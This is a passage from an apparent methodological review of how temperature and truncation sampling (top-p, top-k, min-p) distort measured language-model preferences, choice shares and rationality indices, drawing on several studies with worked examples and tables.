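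Abels and colleagues wanted to raise the temperature, because the simulated answers varied less than those of real people, but without moving the means. Their correction multiplies each rescaled probability by a second factor:

q(k) is proportional to p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Here p(k) is the original probability of answer k, r(k) is its value on the scale, and the researchers solve for the number β that keeps the mean at its temperature-1 value. In the example above, a temperature of 2 lowers the mean from 3.85 to 3.47, and a β of about 0.23 restores it. The method keeps the ranking by mean rating in its temperature-1 order, but this choice of reference point doesn't show that temperature 1 is correct.

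### Text written before the answer

If a model writes even a few words before it names an option, temperature affects those words too, and they become part of the context in which the model chooses. Suppose a model answering the portfolio question begins by discussing either return, with probability 0.6, or risk, with probability 0.4. After a sentence about return it chooses the safer portfolio 45% of the time, and after a sentence about risk, 95% of the time. At temperature 1 the safer portfolio's overall share is

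0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.65

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the frequency of the more common opening, which discusses return, to 69%. It also makes the model more likely to pick the portfolio it already favors after each opening. The overall share of responses choosing the safer portfolio falls to 58%, and at a temperature of 0.25 it falls to 42%. Under greedy decoding, the model always discusses return and never chooses the safer portfolio. Researchers who average over prompts set the weight of each prompt themselves, but here the weights are the probabilities of the model's own text, so they also change with temperature.

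Sun and Zhang's diaper study deals with answers of this kind. They define the *pivot token* as the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. In "I would choose to buy **Pampers**", it is the "P" of the brand name. They then define two measures for each run. *Model choice* is the option that the model names. *Model belief* is the set of probabilities at the pivot token, rescaled to sum to one over the options:

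b(j) = P(j) / sum of P(j') over all options j'

The wording before the pivot varies from run to run, and so do the probabilities at the pivot. Sun and Zhang nevertheless prove that the average belief over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model chooses each option. The argument has three steps:

1. Take one run and hold fixed everything the model wrote before the pivot.
2. Given that text, and given that the next token names an option, the probability that it names option j is exactly b(j).
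3. Average over all the texts that could precede the pivot, weighting each by how often the sampler produces it. The average of b(j) is then the overall probability of choosing j.

The proof assumes that the sampler draws every token from the model's unscaled probabilities, at temperature 1 and without truncation. At another temperature, step 2 fails because the sampler draws the pivot from rescaled probabilities while b(j) uses the original ones. Rescaling b(j) to match restores the equality, but this gives the choice share at that temperature, not the share at temperature 1, because the preceding texts still come from the altered distribution.

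Sun and Zhang used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They told the model it was in a shop and asked it to buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices, at temperature 1. The interface returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and they used these to calculate the beliefs. The pivot came at the sixth token on average, with a standard deviation of nearly five.

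GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers at prices below 30 cents, and about half the time at 34 cents. Demand curves based on choices and on beliefs were almost identical, as expected from the proof. A regression on either measure gave the same price coefficient, −0.463.

Sun and Zhang needed far fewer runs with beliefs than with choices. The variance of a choice is the variance of the belief plus the average of b(j) × (1 − b(j)), which measures the randomness of the final draw. Averaged over the 16 prices, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, so matching the precision of beliefs took about 24 times as many runs with choices. They needed 5 runs per price with beliefs and 93 with choices to estimate the price coefficient within 10% of its full-sample value with 95% confidence.

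The opening words had little effect in this case. In the same figures, differences in belief between runs accounted for only about 4% of the variance in choices. Openings such as "I would choose" and "Based on the information provided" contain no argument for either brand, so they did little to change the model's answer.

Sun and Zhang tested temperature at a Pampers price of 31 cents, where Pampers had a clear lead. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.8, above which the replies became incoherent. At temperature 1, choices and beliefs gave nearly the same average share. Below 1, the choices overstated Pampers' lead, while the average belief stayed close to the temperature-1 share. Above 1, both measures moved towards an even split, but the choices moved more.

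The shift in average belief above temperature 1 is the most informative result here because it must have come from the text before the pivot. Sun and Zhang calculated belief from the original probabilities, so rescaling at the pivot could not have changed it. The shift affected the size of the lead. Reversing the ranking, as in the portfolio example, would require openings that favour one option or the other more strongly.

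### Choices after reasoning

Reasoning text has a stronger effect. Many current models can write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning in a game where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Foster also co-authored the portfolio study.

In the game, Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column earns more when they differ. Row's prize for Top with Left is k times a base amount, and every other prize is one or two times that amount. In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the opponent gains nothing by favouring either action. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever the value of k. Column should play Left with probability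 1/k, which makes Top and Bottom earn Row the same on average.

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three proprietary ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), with k set to 2, 4 and 8. Letters replaced the names of the actions. Each version of the game had 12 prompts, covering every combination of three letter pairs, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions and two listing orders. Open-weight models answered each prompt 40 times and proprietary models 10 times. All runs with reasoning used a temperature of 1, except those with Haiku, which used its default.

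The table gives the results for the open-weight models at k = 8 and temperature 1, where equilibrium play would be 50% Top and 12.5% Left.

| Model | Top, immediate | Top, reasoning | Left, immediate | Left, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.3% | 99.4% | 52.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.2% | 99.7% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55.4% | 96.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% |

With the same weights and temperature, reasoning shifted Qwen3.8 from choosing Left slightly more than half the time to choosing Right almost every time. Reasoning also made most choices as Row nearly deterministic. With it, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time at k = 8. For 65 of Gemma 4's 72 Row prompts at k = 4 and k = 8, all 40 replies chose Top. The models often worked out the equilibrium correctly but then picked one action. One Gemma 4 trace includes the statement that equilibrium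 play would mean flipping a coin, followed by "But since I have to pick one".

At k = 2 the two actions are equivalent, and models playing Row with reasoning almost always chose the action listed first. Each open-weight model gave 1,440 replies, and Gemma 4 chose the first action every time, Nemotron all but twice and Qwen3.8 all but eight times. Each proprietary model chose it in 348 to 355 of its 360 replies. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so every model chose Top in 49% to 50% of replies, which looks like mixing when the results are pooled. If a model were mixing evenly, two replies to the same prompt would agree half the time, but they agreed 94% to 100% of the time.

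Preference studies that average over option orders can find an even split when the model always picks the same position, as GPT-4o did when it answered "A" every time it chose between money and a car. Reporting the split for each order separately would distinguish a strong position bias from a near-even split in every prompt.

Foster also removed the game and asked the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, using nine values from 1/100 to 99/100. With reasoning, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter in every reply where the two probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 such replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Telling a model to choose a letter two thirds of the time therefore had almost the same result as telling it to choose that letter 99% of the time.

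The models understood the instruction but failed to produce random choices. When Foster gave them a tool that returned random numbers, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what following the instruction exactly would produce in samples of that size. Randomising on instruction is a different task from expressing a preference, but if a model settles on whichever option its reasoning favours, slight and overwhelming preferences will both produce splits close to 100/0.

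Higher temperatures did not fix the problem. Foster varied temperature only for immediate answers from the open-weight models, and kept a setting only if at least 95% of an initial batch of replies were valid. As temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.25, the less common action in each game prompt went from an average of 9.3% of Qwen3.8's choices to 31.4%. For Gemma 4, the average rose only from 1.5% at 0.25 to 6.9% at 1.5, as expected if its logit gaps are large.

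The added randomness pushed choices towards an even split, whether or not that was the right answer. Gemma 4's share of Left at k = 8 rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%. In the task with stated probabilities, Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 points at temperature 0.25 to 9.1 at temperature 1, then rose slightly to 9.5 at 1.25. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, across six temperatures.

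### The probability of the final token

When a model immediately gives a one-letter answer, the probability of the letter is the probability of the choice. After a reasoning trace, the letter's probability is conditional on that particular trace, which has usually determined the letter by the time the model writes "Therefore, I choose".

In 20 traces that Foster read, Haiku's choice matched the argument it had taken up many tokens before the final letter, so randomness can enter at that earlier point. All 20 came from prompts in which Haiku played Column, and ten ended in each action. In the ten that ended in Right, Haiku cited that action's larger weight in the equilibrium. In the ten that ended in Left, it treated the actions as tied and picked the one with higher joint earnings.

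Suppose 60% of a model's traces argue for A and end with a 99% probability of "A", while 40% argue for B and end with a 1% probability of "A". The probability of choosing A is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

A researcher who reads the final token's probability in one run will see either 99% or 1%. These are log-odds of 4.6 or −4.6, although the log-odds of the choice itself are only 0.40.

Sun and Zhang's proof still applies to complete runs at temperature 1, so averaging the final-token probabilities over many traces gives the right share. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the wrong share. In this example the average is 0.92, which corresponds to about 71% for A. Reading probabilities also takes almost as many runs as counting answers, because the variance of the final-token probability is 96% of the variance of the choice itself.

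Multiplying the final token's log-odds by T cannot undo the effect of temperature on the whole trace either. Applying a temperature of 2 to that token alone would lower A's share only slightly, from 59.8% to 58.2%. Applying it to the whole trace could also raise or lower how often the reasoning supports A, and the multiplication would not correct for that change.

Sun and Zhang note that the pivot token can be hard to identify in proprietary models, because some interfaces return only the final answer and the reasoning may cover several options before the final choice. The providers in Foster's study returned summaries of the reasoning instead of full traces. For such models, the remaining method is to run the whole process many times and count the answers, which gives the choice split for that prompt, reasoning mode and temperature.

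## How truncation removes minority answers

At any temperature above zero, a model has some chance of giving its less likely answer. Truncation can reduce that chance to zero. If the probabilities are 92% for "A" and 8% for "B", a common truncation setting makes every answer "A", and a researcher who counts answers will record a unanimous preference. Researchers designed common truncation rules to improve stories and other long texts, but samplers apply them to every token, including a one-letter choice.

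### Three rules designed for text quality

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, sampled each word of a story from the ten most likely candidates. Searching for the most probable text gave them common phrases and repetition, while sampling from the whole vocabulary sometimes produced very unlikely words. The model had not seen such mistakes in training, so they could damage the text that followed. Their rule, top-k, has three steps:

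1. Sort the tokens by probability.
2. Keep the k most likely tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero.
3. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they again sum to one.

A fixed k works badly in some contexts, because the number of words that could come next varies from one or two to hundreds. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They worked with GPT-2 Large and blamed its incoherent text on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together drawn fairly often.

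*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, typically 0.05 to 0.1, of the most likely token's probability. The method was meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the human ratings behind the claim that min-p produces better text and found a significant advantage in only one of 12 comparisons after correcting for multiple tests.

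Truncation also has a theoretical justification. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. Both letters are valid answers in a forced choice, so this guarantee gives no reason to remove the less likely one.

The table applies each rule at temperature 1 to menus in which the options hold all the probability.

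| Original split | Top-p = 0.9 | Min-p = 0.1 | Top-k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88/12 | 88/12 | 88/12 | 88/12 |
| 90.5/9.5 | 100/0 | 90.5/9.5 | 90.5/9.5 |
| 92/8 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 92/8 |
| 60/32/8 | 65/35/0 | 60/32/8 | 65/35/0 |

With top-p at 0.9, an 88% option does not reach the required total alone, so the sampler also keeps the second option, with its full 12%. A 92% option reaches the total alone, so the sampler removes the other option. In the three-option menu, the first two options have 60% and 32%, which total 92%, so the sampler removes the third. Dividing the remaining two by 0.92 gives 65% and 35%. Their ratio does not change, so their log-odds stay at 0.63.

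### A ceiling on observable log-odds

With two options, top-p keeps the minority answer only if the majority's probability is below p. The log-odds of the truncated probabilities are therefore either below ln(p/(1 − p)) or infinite. Min-p with base value m keeps the minority answer only if its probability is at least m times the majority's, so the largest finite log-odds are ln(1/m).

| Rule | Minority share needed to survive | Limit on finite log-odds |
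|---|---|---|
| Top-p = 0.8 | more than 20% | 1.39 |
| Top-p = 0.9 | more than 10% | 2.20 |
| Top-p = 0.95 | more than 5% | 2.94 |
| Min-p = 0.1 | at least 9.1% | 2.30 |
| Min-p = 0.05 | at least 4.8% | 3.00 |

Top-p sampling at 0.9 leaves an 89/11 split unchanged but turns a 91/9 split into 100/0, although the two splits show almost the same preference. It also turns a 99.99/0.01 split into 100/0, although the log-odds of that split are about four times those of 91/9. A study with this setting can therefore rank mild preferences by strength, but not strong ones.

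The limit applies to the probabilities, so a small sample can exceed it by chance. Twenty draws from an 88/12 split will sometimes give nineteen "A" answers and one "B", a log-odds of 2.94.

Averaging over option orders can also hide the ceiling. Suppose a model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 85% when it comes second. With top-p at 0.9, the shares become 100% and 85%, and the average rises from 90% to 92.5%. The pooled log-odds are then 2.51, which is finite but above the ceiling, and the truncation can't be detected from the pooled split alone. Separate results for each order would show that the model always chose x when x came first.

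### Stray tokens and larger menus

Truncation rules work on tokens and treat the listed options like any other text. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.55, "The" has 0.25 and "B" has 0.20. With k = 2, the sampler keeps only "A" and "The", so the model can never answer "B". If the researcher discards replies that begin with "The", the recorded split is 100/0, compared with 73/27 without truncation. Counting each such reply as half a vote for each option gives 84/16, even though the model never chose B.

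Different spellings of one answer create a similar problem, because truncation can remove one spelling and reverse the majority. Suppose that at temperature 1, "B" has a probability of 0.47, "A" has 0.45 and " A" with a leading space has 0.08. Option A leads with 53%. Top-p at 0.9 removes " A", because the other two tokens already total 0.92, and option B then leads with 51%.

Stray tokens can also keep top-p from removing an option. If "A" has probability 0.88, "B" has 0.03 and the remaining 0.09 is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, top-p at 0.9 keeps "B" because "A" alone falls short of 0.9. The log-odds are 3.38, well above the two-option limit of 2.20. Min-p is more predictable here because it compares each token with the most likely one, so the tail makes no difference as long as the most likely token is one of the options.

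Top-p can even remove an option that survives when paired with each rival. Suppose the same logits from the 60/32/8 menu apply when the model sees two options at a time. The third option would receive 12% against the first and 20% against the second, so it would survive both comparisons at p = 0.9. With all three on the menu, the model never chooses it. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) extends Luce's theory of choice to options that people never pick from some menus. One of its axioms requires that an option with some chance of being chosen when paired with each rival also have some chance when all of them are present. In this example, top-p violates the axiom and min-p does not.

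When a model writes before it answers, truncation applies to that text as well. Suppose the first token of a reply leads to a discussion of return with probability 0.92 or of risk with probability 0.08. The model chooses the safer portfolio 15% of the time after discussing return and always after discussing risk, so it chooses that portfolio 22% of the time overall. Top-p at 0.9 removes the token that leads to risk, and the share falls to 15%. Top-p removes neither portfolio at the final choice, so a researcher who inspected only the last token would find no truncation.

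### The order of temperature and truncation

Most samplers apply both temperature and truncation, and the result can depend on the order. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns an 80/20 split into 94/6. If the sampler then applies top-p at 0.9, it removes the minority answer. If it applies top-p first, it keeps both answers because the majority answer's 80% is below the 90% threshold, and the temperature then changes the split to 94/6.

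Raising the temperature before applying top-p can keep a minority answer from being removed. At temperature 2, a 92/8 split becomes 77/23, so top-p at 0.9 keeps both answers. Applying top-p first would remove the minority answer before the higher temperature could raise its share.

| Split at temperature 1 | Temperature | Temperature, then top-p = 0.9 | Top-p = 0.9, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
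| 80/20 | 0.5 | 100/0 | 94/6 |
| 92/8 | 2 | 77/23 | 100/0 |

If temperature comes first, a two-option choice becomes unanimous when

logit gap ≥ T × ln(p/(1 − p))

If temperature is applied before truncation, with p = 0.9, the cutoff at a temperature of 0.5 is a logit gap of 1.10, so the minority answer disappears for any preference that is 75/25 or stronger at temperature 1. At a temperature of 2, it disappears only when that preference is at least 98.8/1.2. If truncation comes first, the cutoff is a gap of 2.20 at every temperature. The sampler then divides the surviving gap by T, which limits the observed log-odds to 4.39 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.10 at a temperature of 2.

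Top-k gives the same result whether it is applied before or after temperature, because temperature does not change which tokens are the most likely. With min-p, the order matters. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model completed a sentence about a rainbow. At temperature 1, the next word was "light" with a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" with 1.3%. At temperature 3, these probabilities were 34.4% and 8.1%, and min-p removed all other tokens, leaving an 81/19 split. Applying min-p before temperature, with any base value in the recommended range, would have removed "sunlight" and made "light" certain.

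Published descriptions do not always make clear whether temperature was applied before or after truncation. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues applied it after truncation in their first human study and before truncation in their second. If a preference study reports only "temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9", readers cannot tell at what split the minority answer disappears. For a two-option choice, it disappears at 82/18 if temperature is applied first and at 90/10 if truncation is applied first.

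When truncation rules are combined, their order can determine whether a minority answer remains. Together AI, a company that hosts language models, notes in its documentation that some platforms apply top-k first and then top-p. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* warns that the order of samplers changes the final distribution. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.80, "B" has 0.08, "C" has 0.07 and other tokens share 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 keeps "A", "B" and "C", and top-k at 2 then leaves "A" at 91% and "B" at 9%. In the reverse order, top-k first raises "A" to 91%, which already exceeds the top-p threshold, so top-p removes "B".

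*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested the two orders most directly. It measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. Ten open-weight models answered 50 questions from each set three times per sampled setting, reasoning in writing before each answer. For the seven models in the main experiment, reversing the order of temperature and either top-p or min-p changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

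The order of temperature and top-p mattered more at a temperature of 1.3, where some models' text became incoherent. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) scored 16.0% when temperature came first and 37.5% when top-p came first. A temperature of 1.3 gives unlikely tokens more probability, so top-p removes fewer of them if it comes second.

Despite these results, the order can still matter in preference studies at ordinary temperatures. In the 80/20 example at a temperature of 0.5, if the majority answer is correct, changing the order would raise accuracy from 94% to 100%, but it would raise the log-odds from 2.77 to infinity. Accuracy on questions with one right answer also doesn't measure how the sampler treats a minority preference.

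### Removed answers and rare answers

An option can be missing from a set of answers for two reasons. In a *sampling zero*, the sampler could have drawn the option but did not. In a *structural zero*, the option had no chance of being drawn. As Buchanan and Foster point out, softmax without truncation gives every token a positive probability, so at a positive temperature a structural zero in a one-token answer can occur only if truncation or some other rule blocks the token.

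Small samples cannot separate the two. The chance of missing an 8% answer in n independent draws is 0.92 to the power n:

| Draws | Chance of missing an 8% answer | Chance of missing a 1% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 90% |
| 20 | 19% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 37% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.7% |

A hundred unanimous answers therefore rule out an 8% minority in the distribution the sampler drew from, but they do not show whether the model gave the minority answer a negligible probability or the sampler removed it. More draws from the same sampler cannot settle this, because both explanations predict unanimity.

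In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to identify ChatGPT's truncation settings from its answers alone, using versions from December 2022 and January 2023. Asked repeatedly for the result of rolling a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Their estimates for this prompt used 115 samples, and a fair die would almost always show all 20 faces in that many rolls. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the six missing numbers. Truncation may have removed them, but the model might also have favoured other numbers so strongly that these six were very rare even before truncation.

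To estimate p, Ippolito and colleagues approximated ChatGPT's untruncated distribution with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model whose sampling they could control. They chose the version of GPT-3 that best matched ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT gave k different answers to a prompt, they estimated p by adding up the GPT-3 probabilities of the k most likely answers. The estimates for four prompts were 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81. The researchers could not check this average because OpenAI did not disclose the setting. They also list other possible explanations for the results, including uneven distributions in the model itself.

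Access to the probabilities makes the task much easier. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) estimates p by comparing probabilities before and after top-p. In the 60/32/8 example, the first option rises from 0.60 to 0.652. Dividing 0.60 by 0.652 gives 0.92, the total probability of the tokens that survived, so p must be above 0.60 and no higher than 0.92. A preference researcher who can see the original probabilities doesn't need to infer from the answers what truncation removed.

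Researchers who have only sampled answers can check for truncation by looking for a gap in the minority shares. With top-p at 0.9 and two options that together hold all the probability, no prompt has a minority share between 0% and 10%. Suppose a study samples hundreds of answers to each of hundreds of prompts. If many prompts get unanimous answers and many split near 85/15, but none split near 95/5, truncation is a likely cause. The check has to be done separately for each option order, because averages over orders can fall inside the gap.

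### How zeros affect fitted utilities

When all the sampled answers are the same, the log-odds are infinite, so estimating preference strength requires an extra assumption. One common correction adds half an answer to each option's count before calculating the log-odds, and another adds a whole answer. If truncation has removed the minority answer, the estimate depends on which correction the researcher uses and how many times they asked the question.

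| Answers, all for A | Log-odds, half added to each | Log-odds, one added to each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.71 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 6.91 |

All of these rows could come from an original split of 92/8, which has log-odds of 2.44. More answers normally bring an estimate closer to the true value, but here they move it further away.

A Bayesian analysis replaces the added answers with a *prior*, an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which utility gaps are plausible. With twenty unanimous answers and a normal prior centred on zero, the most probable log-odds are 2.13 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 3.83 if it has a standard deviation of 3. Regularisation, which penalises large utilities during fitting, works the same way. In each case the researcher's assumption sets the estimated size of the preference, and the data show only its direction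 and that it is probably not small.

When a utility model is fitted to many pairs together, a false zero in one pair also distorts the model's predictions for the others. Suppose the untruncated splits are 80/20 for x over y, 80/20 for y over z and 94/6 for x over z. A Bradley–Terry model fits these exactly, with a utility gap of 2.77 between x and z. Min-p at 0.1 removes the minority answer from the last pair only. A standard fit to the truncated answers, with equal numbers from each pair, raises the gap to 3.27 and predicts 84/16 for each of the other two pairs, although truncation left their splits at 80/20.

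Such zero probabilities violate a condition of Luce's theorem, that every option has some chance of being chosen over every other. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) lists this condition as Positivity. Echenique and Saito illustrate the problem with Alice, who always chooses wine over soda but occasionally chooses soda over beer. In Luce's model, if Alice never chooses soda over wine, soda must have the lowest possible utility, so she should never choose it over beer either.

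Their solution treats an option's zero probability as a sign that another option in that menu dominates it, not as a measurement of its utility. In one version, the *threshold Luce model*, an option has zero probability when the best option's utility is more than 1 + α times its own. Utilities here are positive numbers proportional to the choice probabilities, so this is the same rule as min-p, with 1 + α equal to one divided by the base value. For example, a base value of 0.1 corresponds to α = 9.

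Unlike temperature, truncation cannot be undone from the answers to a single pair. It turns many different splits into 100/0, so even when p is known, the answers give only a lower bound on the preference strength. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, a structural zero in a clean two-option choice means that the log-odds were at least 2.20. Fitting with this bound instead of an exact 100/0 split would avoid the distortion in the three-pair example.

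When truncation hides the strength of a preference, other pairs can sometimes be used to recover it. Echenique and Saito show that the ratio of two options' utilities is recoverable if a chain of options links them and both options in each neighbouring pair are sometimes chosen. In the example, x beats y by 4 to 1 and y beats z by 4 to 1, so x should beat z by 16 to 1, which matches the original 94/6 split. This calculation assumes that one set of utilities fits all three pairs. If the model's preference for x over z were 99/1 instead, truncation would have removed the answers that could reveal the mismatch.

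## Which coherence statistics move with decoding settings

Researchers also use how often a model picks each option to judge whether its preferences are coherent. A coherence statistic measures how well a set of choices meets a consistency requirement such as transitivity, which requires a model that prefers a to b and b to c to also prefer a to c. Changing the temperature does not affect statistics that use only the order of the choice probabilities, but it can change those that also use their sizes enough to reverse a conclusion about coherence.

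### Statistics that use only the order

Let p(ab) be the share of valid answers that pick a over b. Two versions of transitivity apply to such shares:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if p(ab) and p(bc) are both at least 1/2, then p(ac) is at least 1/2.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same condition, p(ac) is at least as large as the larger of p(ab) and p(bc).

If a model chooses a over b 80% of the time, b over c 60% of the time and a over c 70% of the time, its choices meet the weak requirement but not the strong one, because 70% is less than 80%.

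Neither verdict depends on temperature when each option is a single token in a single prompt. Temperature T turns a share p into

f(p) = p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

The proof has three steps:

1. The odds after rescaling are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. A positive power preserves order, so f(p) is larger than f(q) exactly when p is larger than q.
2. Swapping p and 1 − p swaps the two options, so f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p). An even split therefore stays even, and a share above one half stays above it.
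3. Both requirements only compare shares with one another and with one half. Steps 1 and 2 preserve all of those comparisons, so a requirement that holds at one temperature holds at every other.

Three of the six rationality indices that Buchanan and Foster calculated in their portfolio study use only the signs of log-odds. The monotonicity index is 1 if the model is more likely to choose the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk of the two. The transitivity index applies to three portfolios whose first two comparisons imply a ranking, and is 1 if the third comparison agrees. For continuity, they moved one portfolio in steps from worse than a reference portfolio to better than it, and checked that the log-odds reached or crossed zero on the way.

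The proof fails when several tokens count as one answer. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all tokens that match a label, ignoring spaces and capitalization. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, seven tokens count as "A" and eight as "B", so at extremely high temperatures the ratio of "A" to "B" answers would approach 7 to 8 regardless of the model's preference.

Pooling over prompts also weakens the result. Suppose a model picks a over b 95% of the time in one listing order and 55% in the other, an average of 75%, and picks a over c 74% of the time in both orders. At a temperature of 0.5, the averages become 80% and 89%, so the preference for a over c now appears stronger than the preference for a over b. Weak transitivity still survives pooling over two equally weighted orders, because temperature cannot move such an average across 50%, but strong transitivity may not.

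### Statistics that use the sizes

Many other statistics depend on how lopsided the splits are. The table shows three of them for an option the language model chooses 70% of the time at temperature 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, here in natural-log units. It is also the lowest expected *log loss* that any utility model can achieve on new answers. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability the utility model gave to the observed answer).

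| Temperature | Split | Chance that two answers agree | Entropy, or lowest expected log loss | Reflexivity index if the options are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4/39.6 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 70/30 | 58% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 84.5/15.5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Greedy | 100/0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last column is another of Buchanan and Foster's indices. *Reflexivity* requires a model to treat two identical options alike, so they show it the same portfolio as A and as B and calculate

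reflexivity index = 2 / (1 + exp(|logit gap| / T))

Reflexivity equals twice the share of the less frequent letter. Lowering the temperature makes the same model look more consistent when measured by agreement between repeated answers, but less consistent when measured by reflexivity.

Their *completeness* index is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed labels. As temperature falls, it approaches 1 if the most likely token is a label and 0 otherwise. High temperatures lower it when there are many unlikely tokens besides the labels. In the earlier example with 100,000 stray tokens, completeness is 99.9% at temperature 1 and 11% at temperature 2.

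The remaining index tests the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the requirement that adding an option nobody should want does not change the odds between the other two. Within one prompt, softmax guarantees this. A new prompt with a third option can produce new logits, so whether the odds stay the same is a matter for experiment. Let D be the change in the log-odds of a over b at temperature 1 when a third option c joins the menu. Then

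IIA index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D| / T))

An index of 1 means that the odds did not change. A shift of 1 in the log-odds gives an index of 0.24 at temperature 0.5, 0.54 at temperature 1 and 0.76 at temperature 2. A researcher could therefore describe the same response to an irrelevant option as a mild or a severe failure, depending on the temperature.

### The six indices for twelve models

Buchanan and Foster calculated all six indices at temperature 1 without truncation. Truncation would break the softmax formula that the indices are based on. For open-weight models, they used 170 prompts with identical portfolios, 680 in which one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, 1,080 for transitivity, 660 for continuity and 930 for IIA, where the added portfolio had a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. They removed any constant preference for a letter before calculating the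 monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and IIA indices.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table lists the other four indices, sorted by IIA score from lowest to highest. The last column roughly converts the IIA score into percentage points of investment return by solving the formula for the shift in log-odds and dividing that shift by the model's scale parameter κ, which is in logits per point of return.

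| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | IIA shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.8 |
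| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 4.1 |

Gemma 4 31B has the worst IIA score and Llama 3.1 8B the best, but in units of return the irrelevant option moved Llama more than twice as far as Gemma. Llama scores well because its logit gaps are small, so a large change in relative value barely moves its log-odds. The conversion to return is approximate, since each score is an average over many menus and κ comes from other menus. Still, it shows that IIA scores can rank models by how much an irrelevant option sways them only if the models share a scale.

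Buchanan and Foster observe that models with low reflexivity tend to have low IIA scores, and suggest that sensitivity to position causes both. But both formulas also contain the logit gap divided by T, so a model with large logits will tend to score low on both for that reason alone. Two models do not fit the pattern. Gemma 2 9B has high reflexivity and low IIA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has low reflexivity and high IIA.

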